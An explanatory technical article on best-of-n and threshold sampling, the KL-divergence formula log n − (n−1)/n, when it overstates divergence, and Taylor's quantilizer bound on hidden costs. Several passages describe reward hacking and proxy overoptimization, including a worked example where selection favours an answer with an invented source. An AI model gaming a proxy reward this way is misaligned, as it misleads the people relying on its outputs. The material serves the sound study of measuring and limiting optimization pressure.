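# Best-of-n and rejection sampling as measured optimization pressure

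## Best-of-n sampling, proxy rewards and KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's outputs without further training. A developer samples n answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. The scoring function is usually a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Researchers often use best-of-n as a baseline for reinforcement learning, and according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, chat products often use related techniques in "Pro" tiers that use extra computation on each query. The developers of Llama 2 also trained their model on the highest-scoring answers, according to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

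Best-of-n is also convenient for research. A reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want, so selecting hard on its scores can backfire. With best-of-n, a researcher can increase the selection pressure one sample at a time and use a short formula to estimate how far it has shifted the model's behavior.

### The base distribution

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to data. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that to continue a forum thread well, the model has to simulate the forum's members, including their goals and writing styles.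 The pretrained model therefore produces ordinary replies often and bizarre ones rarely, in roughly the same proportions as the training text.

Later training can narrow the distribution to a particular kind of behavior. For WebGPT, which answers questions using a text-only web browser, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people doing the task and trained GPT-3 to issue the same commands. A model that imitates well will mostly do what a demonstrator might have done.

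The base distribution is the distribution of a model's outputs before any selection. It depends on the sampling settings as well as the network. For example, it changes with the temperature, a number that controls how strongly the sampler favors the most likely next words. In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, which they tuned with human evaluations. A "base model" is a model fresh from pretraining, but a base distribution can come from a model at any stage of training. Nakano and colleagues sampled sometimes from a model trained to imitate demonstrators and sometimes from a version trained further with reinforcement learning.

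Typical outputs are not always good. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would produce a model that makes errors even if the training text contained none. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Imitation does offer some assurance that outputs no person would produce are rare. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* builds on this idea. It suggests training a generative model on human actions to supply a trusted base distribution for a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of that distribution. The base distribution needs considerable trust, since the aim is to sample many times without ever getting a bad output.

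Best-of-n sampling changes a system's output without changing the network's weights. In the largest WebGPT system, the imitation model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. Human judges preferred that answer to a single answer from the same imitation model 68% of the time, and to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues would not expect imitation alone to exceed 50% against the demonstrators, although they allow that a model might do so by being less noisy than the people it copies. All 64 answers were ordinary samples from the imitation model, so the improvement came from choosing among them, which required 64 times as much sampling.

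### Two procedures called rejection sampling

The literature often uses "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n. Nakano and colleagues do so, and so does *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). But Beirami and colleagues apply the term to a second procedure as well, which they call rewind-and-repeat and for which "threshold sampling" is a more descriptive name. The two work as follows:

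- Best-of-n: draw n independent outputs from the base distribution and return the one with the highest score.
- Threshold sampling: set a fixed score in advance, draw outputs until one reaches it, and return that one.

A small example shows how best-of-n differs from threshold sampling. Suppose a model can give only ten answers to a question, each with probability 10%, and the reward model scores them 1 to 10. Best-of-3 returns an answer scoring k or less only if all three draws score k or less, which happens with probability (k/10)³. Subtracting the same expression for k − 1 gives the probability of returning the answer scoring k. Threshold sampling with a threshold of 8 discards every answer scoring below 8 and returns each of the remaining three with equal probability.

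| Score | Base distribution | Best-of-3 | Threshold sampling at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 27.1% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 10% | 21.7% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 10% | 16.9% | 33.3% |
| 7 | 10% | 12.7% | 0 |
| 6 | 10% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 5 | 10% | 6.1% | 0 |
| 4 | 10% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0 |

Best-of-3 always takes three draws, but it doesn't guarantee a good answer. One time in a thousand, all three draws are the worst answer, so the user gets that one. Threshold sampling guarantees a score of at least 8, but the number of draws varies. If a fraction w of the base distribution meets the threshold, sampling takes 1/w draws on average, or about 3.3 here, and if no answer can meet it, sampling never stops.

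The name "rejection sampling" has two further uses. Lambert reserves it for a training method in which developers generate many answers, keep the top ones and fine-tune the model on them. In statistics, it refers to a technique that John von Neumann published in 1951, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that best-of-n can differ from it. Von Neumann's method samples from a difficult distribution q by drawing from an easier one, p. It accepts each draw x with probability q(x)/(M·p(x)), where M is at least as large as q(x)/p(x) for every x. Threshold sampling is a special case in which q is the base distribution restricted to the outputs that pass and M is 1/w, so the acceptance probability is 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for the rest. Best-of-n has no such acceptance step, because whether it keeps a given draw depends on the other draws.

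### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score used for selection, and the true reward is what that score is meant to track, such as how helpful or accurate an answer really is. Hilton and Gao of OpenAI (2022) explain that developers need a proxy because judging accuracy requires a person to check carefully, which is impractical for every sample. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and train a model to predict the rest. The WebGPT reward models were trained on around 16,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. Each model gives every answer a single score, and the difference between two scores can be converted into the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other.

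Even human judgments may miss part of what people care about, a problem that Hilton and Gao set aside. In experiments, the true reward is often a stand-in for human judgment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies on its labels.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, where a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control.

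The ten answers can illustrate the law. Let the true reward equal the proxy score for answers 1 to 9, but suppose that answer 10 relies on a convincing invented source, so it gets the top proxy score but has a true reward of 0. A single random draw then has an average true reward of 4.5. Best-of-3 raises the average to about 5.3, because the gain from discarding weak answers outweighs the loss from choosing answer 10 more often. The average falls to 5.0 at n = 4, and from n = 6 onward selection does worse than no selection. At n = 20 the system selects the answer with the invented source 88% of the time, and the average true reward is about 1.1. The average proxy score rises throughout, reaching nearly 9.9 at n = 20, so anyone tracking only the proxy would see steady improvement. Real reward models rarely fail in such a simple way, but Gao and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in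 true reward with trained models.

### KL divergence

To say how much selection is too much, one needs a unit for it. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write p(y) for the probability of output y under the base distribution and q(y) for its probability after selection. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

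with the sum running over all possible outputs. In words: for each output, take the ratio of its probability after selection to its probability before, take the logarithm, and average over the outputs that the selection procedure returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.7, and equals about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

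Suppose a developer keeps only outputs from a subset that holds 1% of the base probability, and redraws until an output falls inside it. Every output in the subset becomes exactly 100 times more likely than before, so the KL divergence from the base distribution is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. For a subset holding 0.1%, it is 6.9 nats, and each further tenfold reduction in the subset's probability adds another 2.3.

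The same calculation applies to threshold sampling, where a score defines the subset. In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 8 keeps 30% of the base distribution, so the KL divergence is log(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. Best-of-3 takes more arithmetic because the ratio differs between answers, and its KL divergence is about 0.43 nats. Most of that comes from the top two answers. The worst answer becomes a hundred times rarer but hardly affects the total, because the average weights each answer by how often it is selected, and best-of-3 almost never selects the worst one.

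The order of the two distributions therefore matters. The divergence is large when selection often produces outputs that the base distribution rarely would, and it is fairly insensitive to what selection leaves out. This is suitable because the worry is about new behavior becoming common. The divergence can also be read as a measure of evidence. For example, seeing an output from the 1% subset makes the odds that someone has restricted the model to that subset 100 times higher.

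Hilton and Gao measure the result of optimization by the average true reward and the amount of optimization by the KL divergence. In their example, optimization restricts samples to a subset of the base distribution, and the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that a base sample falls in that subset, so reaching a rarer subset takes more optimization. The divergence has the advantage of not depending on the reward model's units, since doubling every score would not change which answers best-of-n picks. It also takes almost no computation for best-of-n. The method roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution, so the divergence is close to log n, though the standard formula, log n − (n−1)/n, is slightly lower. Doubling the number of draws adds only about 0.7 nats, which is why Hilton and Gao consider best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

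Researchers also read a small divergence as a sign of safety. Beirami and colleagues write that it implies the model has largely kept its original abilities, and many training methods keep the divergence small by maximizing the reward minus a multiple of it. Gao and colleagues point out that this inference has limits, because a change to a model can add divergence without affecting the reward, and a very small but well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially. They conclude that the divergence tracks the amount of optimization well within one method but should not be used to compare different methods.

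KL divergence does not depend on whether the selected answers are good. Keeping only the 1% of answers that a reward model scores highest gives a divergence of 4.6 nats from the original distribution, whether those answers are the most careful ones or the most persuasive fabrications. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* describes a trade-off in best-of-n sampling, where a larger n raises both the proxy reward and the risk of reward hacking, in which outputs score well without being good. How fast does behavior move from the typical to the extreme as n grows, and when does that start to do harm?

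## Calculating the divergence from the number of samples

Researchers usually have to estimate a KL divergence by comparing the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs. For best-of-n they can calculate it from n alone, whatever the model, prompt or reward model, as long as no two outputs get the same reward.

### Deriving the formula

The first step is to replace each output's proxy reward with its quantile u, the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. An output with u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the base model's outputs. If no scores tie, the quantile of a newly sampled base output is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so 25% of outputs have a quantile of 0.25 or less. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) make the same replacement in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, because it lets them work with a single number between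 0 and 1 instead of the space of possible texts. They argue that it loses little generality.

Best-of-n returns the draw with the highest quantile. By the same reasoning as in the ten-answer example, that quantile is u or less with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the selected output's quantile:

n·u^(n−1)

The base distribution has a density of 1 everywhere on this scale, so n·u^(n−1) is also the density ratio, the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an output at quantile u. With n = 4, selection makes an output at the 90th percentile about 2.9 times as likely, a median output half as likely, and an output at the 10th percentile 1/250 as likely.

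Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du

The last integral is the average value of log u for a selected output. Integration by parts gives −1/n, and so

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The −1/n can also be derived without calculus. If u is uniform, then −log u behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once a minute on average. The highest of n quantiles corresponds to the shortest of n such waits. With n independent events pending, the first arrives n times as fast, after 1/n of a minute on average. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) similarly converts the rewards into exponential variables, the standard model of waiting times, compares the largest of n with a single one, and arrives at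 the same expression.

The calculation so far gives the divergence over quantiles, but we want the divergence over outputs. The two are equal if every output has its own reward, because each quantile then belongs to exactly one output. Mroueh states that the formula is exact when the reward is one-to-one, there are infinitely many possible outputs, and the cumulative distribution of rewards is continuous and strictly increasing. A set of ten answers fails the last two conditions, but the formula is still close when n is small. For best-of-3 in the earlier example, it gives 0.432 nats and the exact sum is 0.427.

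### Origin and use of the formula

Order statistics are the values in a sample sorted from smallest to largest, and best-of-n is the case of the largest value. In *Information properties of order statistics and spacings*, Ebrahimi, Soofi and Zahedi (2004) showed that the KL divergence between an order statistic and the distribution behind the sample is the same whatever that distribution is, so one can compute it using uniform random numbers. Statisticians knew this well before anyone applied it to language models.

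*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) is the usual citation for the formula in work on language models. The paper compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning for summarizing Reddit posts, and states the formula without a derivation in a footnote to an appendix. It uses the formula to calculate each best-of-n system's divergence from the model trained on human-written summaries, which was 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.2 nats for n = 512.

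OpenAI's Hilton and Gao repeated the formula in 2022 on the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a probability above zero. Language models do not meet this condition, because any answer they can write has a positive probability. Researchers still treated the formula as exact. Gao and colleagues used it for the horizontal axis of their overoptimization curves, and Mroueh lists six works that assumed equality. Beirami and colleagues then proved that the formula is only an upper bound for language models. More recent theory tends to state the assumption explicitly. For instance, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, use the formula on the condition that independent samples almost surely have distinct rewards.

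### From samples to nats

The table compares the formula with log n, the divergence from keeping exactly the top 1/n of the base distribution.

| n | log n | KL divergence of best-of-n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

The correction matters most for small n. At n = 2, log n is more than three times too high. For large n the correction is almost exactly one nat, which makes the formula easy to invert: reaching k nats takes roughly

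n ≈ e^(k+1)

samples. That is about 55 samples for 3 nats, 400 for 5 nats and 60,000 for 10 nats. Each further nat multiplies the sampling cost by e, or about 2.7. When Gao and colleagues extended their experiments from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000, they paid for sixty times as many samples and gained about 4 nats.

Reinforcement learning routinely produces larger divergences. The two final summarization models that Stiennon and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning were 18 and 14 nats from their starting points. Best-of-n would need about 180 million samples per prompt to reach 18 nats, and about 3 million to reach 14. These sample counts put a practical limit on the pressure that best-of-n can apply, though they don't show which method produces better summaries.

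These figures also depend on the direction of the divergence. Mroueh calculates the reverse divergence, which averages over the base distribution instead of the selected outputs, as n − 1 − log n. At n = 64 that is 58.8 nats, against 3.17 in the usual direction. The reverse divergence is so large because best-of-64 almost eliminates ordinary outputs. A median output becomes more than 10^17 times rarer, since it is selected only if the other 63 draws are all worse. A divergence of 3 nats in the usual direction can therefore occur even when most of the model's typical behavior has disappeared.

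### Win rate and the top 1/n

The win rate is the chance that a selected output scores above a fresh output from the base distribution, with ties counted as half. Beirami and colleagues give a short argument for its value. Draw n + 1 outputs from the base distribution, give n of them to best-of-n and keep the last as the opponent. All n + 1 draws are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change any probability, so each is equally likely to be the highest. The opponent is therefore the highest with probability 1/(n+1). In every other case the highest output is among the n, and best-of-n returns it. Without ties, the win rate is

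n/(n+1)

and with ties it can only be lower. The density gives the same answer, because the win rate is the average quantile of the selected output, and averaging u over n·u^(n−1) gives n/(n+1).

The win rate is 67% for n = 2, 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64. Going from 64 samples to 1,000 raises it by only 1.4 percentage points but nearly doubles the KL divergence. A high win rate is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure a developer has applied.

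A win rate calculated from n applies only to the proxy's scores. WebGPT's reward model would have scored the best-of-64 answer above a single fresh one about 98.5% of the time, while human judges preferred it 68% of the time. Some of that gap comes from errors in the reward model, but some may also come from disagreement among people. When Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to compare pairs of summaries from one of their smaller models, two labelers agreed about 69% of the time.

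Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that for tasks such as dialogue and creative writing, the win rate under the true reward is a better target than the average true reward. Reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so nobody observes the true reward as a number, and Sriraman and Block doubt that a meaningful number exists beyond the ranking.

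For large n, the output selected by best-of-n is in the top 1/n of the distribution only about 63% of the time, although people often describe the method as taking the top 1/n. A single draw misses the top 1/n with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. The chance of landing in the top 1/n is somewhat higher for small n, at 75% for n = 2 and 68% for n = 4.

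A developer who wants an output from the top 1% therefore shouldn't count on 100 samples to include one. A 95% chance of getting at least one takes 299 samples. Threshold sampling at the 99th percentile always returns such an output, after 100 draws on average, with a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 has a lower divergence, 3.6 nats, because its outputs are more spread out, with over a third of them from below the top 1%.

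### Why only the ranking matters

The first step of the calculation replaced the reward model's scores with quantiles, so any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order, such as rescaling them or taking exponentials, leaves the divergence unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues cite this invariance as one of the method's advantages for testing an automatic measure of quality. It also let Gao and colleagues recenter and rescale their reward models after running the experiments without affecting the best-of-n results.

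With best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of samples, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change it. Rescaling does matter for training methods that maximize the reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence. Their ideal solution is the tilted distribution, which multiplies the base probability of each output by the exponential of its reward, scaled by a constant. If the developer doubles the rewards and leaves the penalty alone, the exponents double and the model moves further from its base distribution.

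The formula requires each output to have a fixed score. A reward model that gave every possible answer a fixed but meaningless score would still produce the full log n − (n−1)/n nats of divergence, because the same arbitrary answers would keep winning. If it drew a new random score for every evaluation, best-of-n would pick one of the n samples at random, and the divergence would be zero.

The transformation also has to keep different scores different. An invertible relabeling of outcomes leaves a divergence unchanged. Dytso, Cardone and Rush (2020) use this rule in *Measuring Dependencies of Order Statistics* to show that the statistical dependence between order statistics is the same for every distribution whose cumulative distribution function has an inverse. For coin flips, where most of the sample is tied, the dependence varies with the coin's bias. Rounding a reward model's scores to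 whole numbers also creates ties, and some rewards have them from the start. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of scoring code by the fraction of test cases it passes. Every program that passes seven of ten tests gets the same score, so the quantiles are no longer exactly uniform and a result derived for continuous rewards becomes an approximation.

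## Checking when the formula overstates the divergence

The formula log n − (n−1)/n gives an upper bound on the divergence rather than the exact value when a language model can write the same answer twice or a reward model can give two different answers the same score. At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Beirami and colleagues showed that the error from repeated answers can grow without limit.

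### The exact probability of each output

Beirami and colleagues start with a model that has finitely many possible outputs, each with its own reward. For an output y, let F be the probability that a base sample scores no higher than y, and let F⁻ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The base probability of y is then F − F⁻. The same subtraction as in the ten-answer example, where F was k/10 and F⁻ was (k−1)/10, gives

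P(best-of-n returns y) = F^n − (F⁻)^n

We can compare the exact divergence with the formula by treating each output as an interval on the quantile scale, running from F⁻ to F. Sampling from the model is then equivalent to picking a uniform random point between 0 and 1 and returning the output whose interval contains it. Best-of-n picks n such points and returns the output at the highest one. The highest point has density n·u^(n−1), and the continuous derivation shows that the divergence of this density from the uniform density is exactly log n − (n−1)/n.

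The user, however, receives only an output, which identifies the interval but not the point within it. Best-of-n favors the upper end of each interval, which adds to the divergence between the points without changing which output comes back. The divergence between outputs leaves that part out, so it can only be equal or smaller. Across a narrow interval the density is almost flat and almost nothing is lost, but an output with a large base probability has a wide interval, and the loss can be large.

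### Two equally likely answers

The simplest example that Beirami and colleagues give is a model with two possible answers, each with probability ½, and a reward that favors one of them. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^n. The true divergence is

KL = log 2 − h(1/2^n)

where h(x) = −x log x − (1−x) log(1−x) is the binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty between two outcomes. As n grows, h(1/2^n) shrinks to zero and the divergence approaches log 2, or about 0.69 nats. It can never exceed that, because selection can at most double the probability of an answer that the model already gives half the time.

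| n | True KL divergence (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 5.91 |

From n = 5 onward, the formula gives a higher divergence than this model can reach. A developer who went from 16 samples to 1,000 would use sixty times as much sampling compute for practically the same output distribution, while the formula would give an extra 4 nats of optimization.

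### How large the gap can be

Beirami and colleagues bound the gap between the formula and the true divergence from both sides. Let p(y) be the base probability of output y, and let δ be the largest probability of any output. Then

gap ≤ 2n(n−1) · Σ p(y)² ≤ 2n(n−1) · δ

The sum of squares is the probability that two independent base samples are identical. Since n samples contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the first bound equals four times the expected number of identical pairs in a batch. The formula is therefore accurate when repeats are very rare, which is guaranteed when n²δ is far below 1.

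The formula can be accurate even when the bound is too loose to show it. With 10,000 equally likely outputs and n = 1,000, a batch contains about 50 identical pairs on average, so the bound allows a gap of 200 nats, but the actual gap is about 0.0004 nats. Beirami and colleagues tested uniform distributions over 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 outputs. The formula stayed close to the true divergence as long as n was far below the number of outputs, and the true divergence leveled off once n reached roughly that number. With 10,000 outputs, the gap is only 0.04 nats at n = 10,000 but reaches 1.3 nats at n = 100,000.

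The lower bound depends on ε, the base probability of the highest-scoring output. A batch contains nε copies of that output on average. Once nε is well above 1, best-of-n returns that output almost every time, and the true divergence approaches log(1/ε). The formula keeps growing as log n, so the gap grows without limit, like log(nε). In the two-answer example with n = 1,000, nε is 500 and log(nε) is 6.2. The gap is 5.2 nats, one nat less than log(nε), because of the formula's correction term.

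The true divergence can also level off and then rise again. In another of their examples, the best of five outputs has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. With a few dozen samples, best-of-n nearly always returns the best of the four common outputs, and the divergence stays near log 4, or 1.4 nats, until n is large enough for the rare output to appear. At n = 1,000 the divergence is about 1.8 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. The true divergence then climbs toward log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, as the rare output becomes the usual result.

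### Essays and capital cities

Whether the gap matters in practice depends on how many different answers a prompt allows. Suppose a model's most likely essay on some topic has a probability of e^−50, or about 2 in 10^22. At n = 60,000, the largest number of samples Gao and colleagues used, the gap is then at most about a trillionth of a nat, so the formula is exact for practical purposes.

The formula overstates the divergence when one response is already very likely, as with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Suppose the model answers with the same short sentence 90% of the time and the reward model scores that sentence highest. Best-of-20 then returns it practically always, so the true divergence is log(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats. The formula gives 2.0 nats, about twenty times too much.

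Beirami and colleagues tested this question and three other prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, on Gemma 9B, an open-weight Google model. The other prompts asked the model to explain what a computer motherboard does, give three tips for staying healthy, and rewrite a sentence about tomorrow's rain as a yes/no question. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and used the model's own log-probability for each answer as the reward. For the two prompts with the least varied answers, the formula was already loose at around n = 20. Rewarding short answers instead gave similar results.

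This test shows that the gap occurs with a real model, but not how often. Beirami and colleagues describe the prompts as cherry-picked, and both rewards tend to favor answers that the model is likely to repeat. With the log-probability reward, the top-scoring answer is by definition the most probable one, so ε is as large as it can be. If a reward model scored an unusual phrasing highest, ε would be smaller and the formula would stay accurate up to a larger n.

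### Estimating the divergence from the chosen output

The exact calculation needs F and F⁻ for every possible output, which nobody can list for a language model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only n and the base probability ε of the output that best-of-n actually returned:

d(ε) = (1−ε)^n · [ log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + (1 − (1−ε)^n) · log( (1 − (1−ε)^n) / ε )

The estimator treats the returned output as the best one possible, so its interval runs from 1 − ε to 1. The second term is the exact contribution of an output in that position, and the first applies the continuous calculation to everything below it. The result is almost the same as the original formula when nε is tiny, and close to log(1/ε) when nε is large. Finding ε takes no extra sampling, because it is the product of the probabilities the language model gives to each token (a word or part of a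 word) in the output.

For the two-answer model, the estimator gives 0.18 nats at n = 2 and 0.50 at n = 4, slightly above the true values of 0.13 and 0.46. By n = 16 it matches the true value to two decimal places. The exact divergence is infeasible to compute for Gemma, so Beirami and colleagues compared the estimator with a tighter upper bound calculated from 100 samples per prompt. For the two prompts where the formula was loose, the estimator was very close to this bound.

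An estimate from a single batch can be far off, even though the average over many batches is correct. In the five-output example at n = 1,000, the correct value is 1.8 nats. About one batch in ten contains the rare output, and the estimator then gives 5.9 nats. The other batches give 1.4 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the estimate always lies between zero and the original formula, and that it is an upper bound on the true divergence when ε is the probability of the best possible output. The developer knows only the probability of the winning output, which may not be the best possible one. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate is still an upper bound when averaged over winning outputs. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture, but Beirami and colleagues don't prove it. Anyone who needs a proven bound can average log((1 − (1−ε)^n)/ε) over the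 winning outputs instead. That average is never below the true divergence, but it is about one nat too high when outputs rarely repeat, so the original formula is the better bound in that case.

### Tied scores and continuous outputs

Beirami and colleagues assumed that no two outputs have the same reward. Mroueh considers this unrealistic and proves the same upper bound without it and without requiring a finite number of possible outputs. The bound therefore holds for systems with continuous outputs, such as image generators, and for rewards that give many outputs the same score.

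Mroueh's proof uses the data processing inequality: applying the same transformation to two random variables can never increase the KL divergence between their distributions. The proof starts with the waiting times from the continuous derivation, where the distribution of the longest of n waiting times has a KL divergence of exactly log n − (n−1)/n from that of a single one. One transformation turns waiting times into rewards, and another turns each reward into an output by sampling among the outputs with that reward in proportion to their base probabilities. Neither can increase the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the best-of-n and base output distributions.

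The same argument also bounds other measures of change, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest change that selection makes to the probability of any event. Mroueh's bound on this distance is n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)), which is 0.47 for n = 4 and 0.92 for n = 64.

Ties lower the divergence in the same way as repeated outputs. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, derive the density ratio when best-of-n breaks ties at random:

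(F^n − (F⁻)^n) / (F − F⁻)

When scores tie, F − F⁻ is the probability of drawing any output with the given score. Suppose a test suite passes or fails each program, and half of the model's programs pass. The two-answer calculation then applies exactly, and the divergence cannot exceed log 2 even if the model never writes the same program twice. If the developer set ε to the tiny probability of the individual program, the estimator from the previous section would return nearly the full value of the formula, which is still an upper bound but a very loose one. Setting ε to the share of base outputs with the winning score corrects this.

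Human ratings produce many ties because raters use only a few distinct scores. These ties limit the divergence, since best-of-n can do no more than return a top-rated output every time. If 60% of the outputs share the top score, for instance, the limit is about 0.5 nats. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) exponentially reweighted a fixed set of 1,600 summaries toward those that a single rater had scored highly. The divergence could reach 2 nats in only 2 of 32 combinations of rater and quality, such as coherence or fluency. Best-of-n has the same ceiling as exponential reweighting, but the formula gives 2 nats at about 19 samples regardless of ties.

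### Measuring a particular system

As a quick first check, a developer can count the pairs of samples in each batch that are identical or have tied scores, then average the count over many batches for the same prompt. Four times this average estimates the upper bound on the gap. For example, if batches of 16 average one such pair per hundred batches, the formula is too high by at most about 0.04 nats. A high count is a reason to use the estimator, though it does not prove that the formula is wrong, as the example with 10,000 outputs shows.

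To check this, the developer needs to log the base probability of every chosen output. That probability must be calculated with the same settings used to sample the output, including the temperature and any truncation (discarding unlikely tokens before each draw). Suppose a model chooses among three one-token answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. Someone who sampled at 0.5 but calculated probabilities at 1 would record a divergence of 0.09 nats before doing any selection.

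Changing the sampling settings also changes the maximum divergence that selection can cause. If the reward model gives the highest score to the most common of the three answers, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts this maximum from 0.5 nats to 0.2. If it gives the highest score to the rarest answer, the maximum rises from 2.3 nats to 3.8, but best-of-20 finds that answer only 36% of the time instead of 88%. The formula gives 2.0 nats for best-of-20 in all four cases.

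Some commercial services return text without probabilities. For these cases, Schweisthal and colleagues draw a separate pool of samples for each prompt and count how many score below a given output and how many tie with it. They use these counts to estimate the density ratio, which they need to predict the true reward of best-of-n from past data. The average logarithm of that ratio over the chosen outputs is the KL divergence, so the same counts can also give a rough estimate of the divergence. The pool should be much larger than n, because the chosen outputs come from the top of the distribution, where a small pool has few samples.

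The last step is to average the divergence over prompts. The formula gives the same number for every prompt, but the actual divergence can vary widely between them. If half of a system's prompts ask for essays and half resemble the question about France, the divergence of best-of-20 is near 2.0 nats for the essays and near 0.1 for the short answers, so the average is about 1.1.

### Which way the error runs in published results

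When researchers use the formula to place best-of-n on a plot of reward or win rate against KL divergence, the plot can overstate best-of-n's divergence but never understate it. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published curves conservative.

In the two-answer example, best-of-64 has a win rate of 75% and a true divergence of 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 nats. The win rate is below the usual n/(n+1), or 98.5%, because half of the fresh base outputs are the same top answer and therefore tie. Beirami and colleagues show that repeated outputs lower the win rate by at most (n−1)δ/2. Unlike the gap in the divergence, this shortfall cannot exceed one half.

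The error is also safe for a developer who wants to keep best-of-n within a fixed divergence, since the true value will be no higher than the calculated one. But it misleads a researcher trying to find the divergence at which true reward starts to fall, because the decline appears to start at a higher divergence than it does. If a system's answers get worse after 0.7 nats, the decline might appear to start at 3. A developer who then used 3 nats as a limit for reinforcement learning, where researchers usually estimate the divergence from the models' own probabilities, would allow too much optimization.

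## Bounding rare harmful outputs under best-of-n and quantilization

The KL divergence is an average over outputs, so it can stay small while one rare output becomes far more common. A developer who worries about rare but serious harm therefore needs a limit on how much selection can raise the probability of any single output. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a selection rule built around such a limit, and best-of-n has a very similar one.

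### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor's 2016 workshop paper proposed quantilizers as an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest expected score. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. A maximizer will make the most profitable trade even if it crashes the market. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by the same goal but picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, in proportion to their base probabilities. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. With q = 1 the quantilizer copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer.

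Taylor's guarantee concerns hidden cost, meaning harm that the score misses. Let p(y) be the base probability of output y, Q(y) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(y) its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of outputs in the top fraction by 1/q and drops the rest, so for every output

Q(y) ≤ p(y)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

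Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(y)·c(y)

The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. The proof's only assumption about the cost is that it is never negative, so the bound also covers harms that nobody has thought of.

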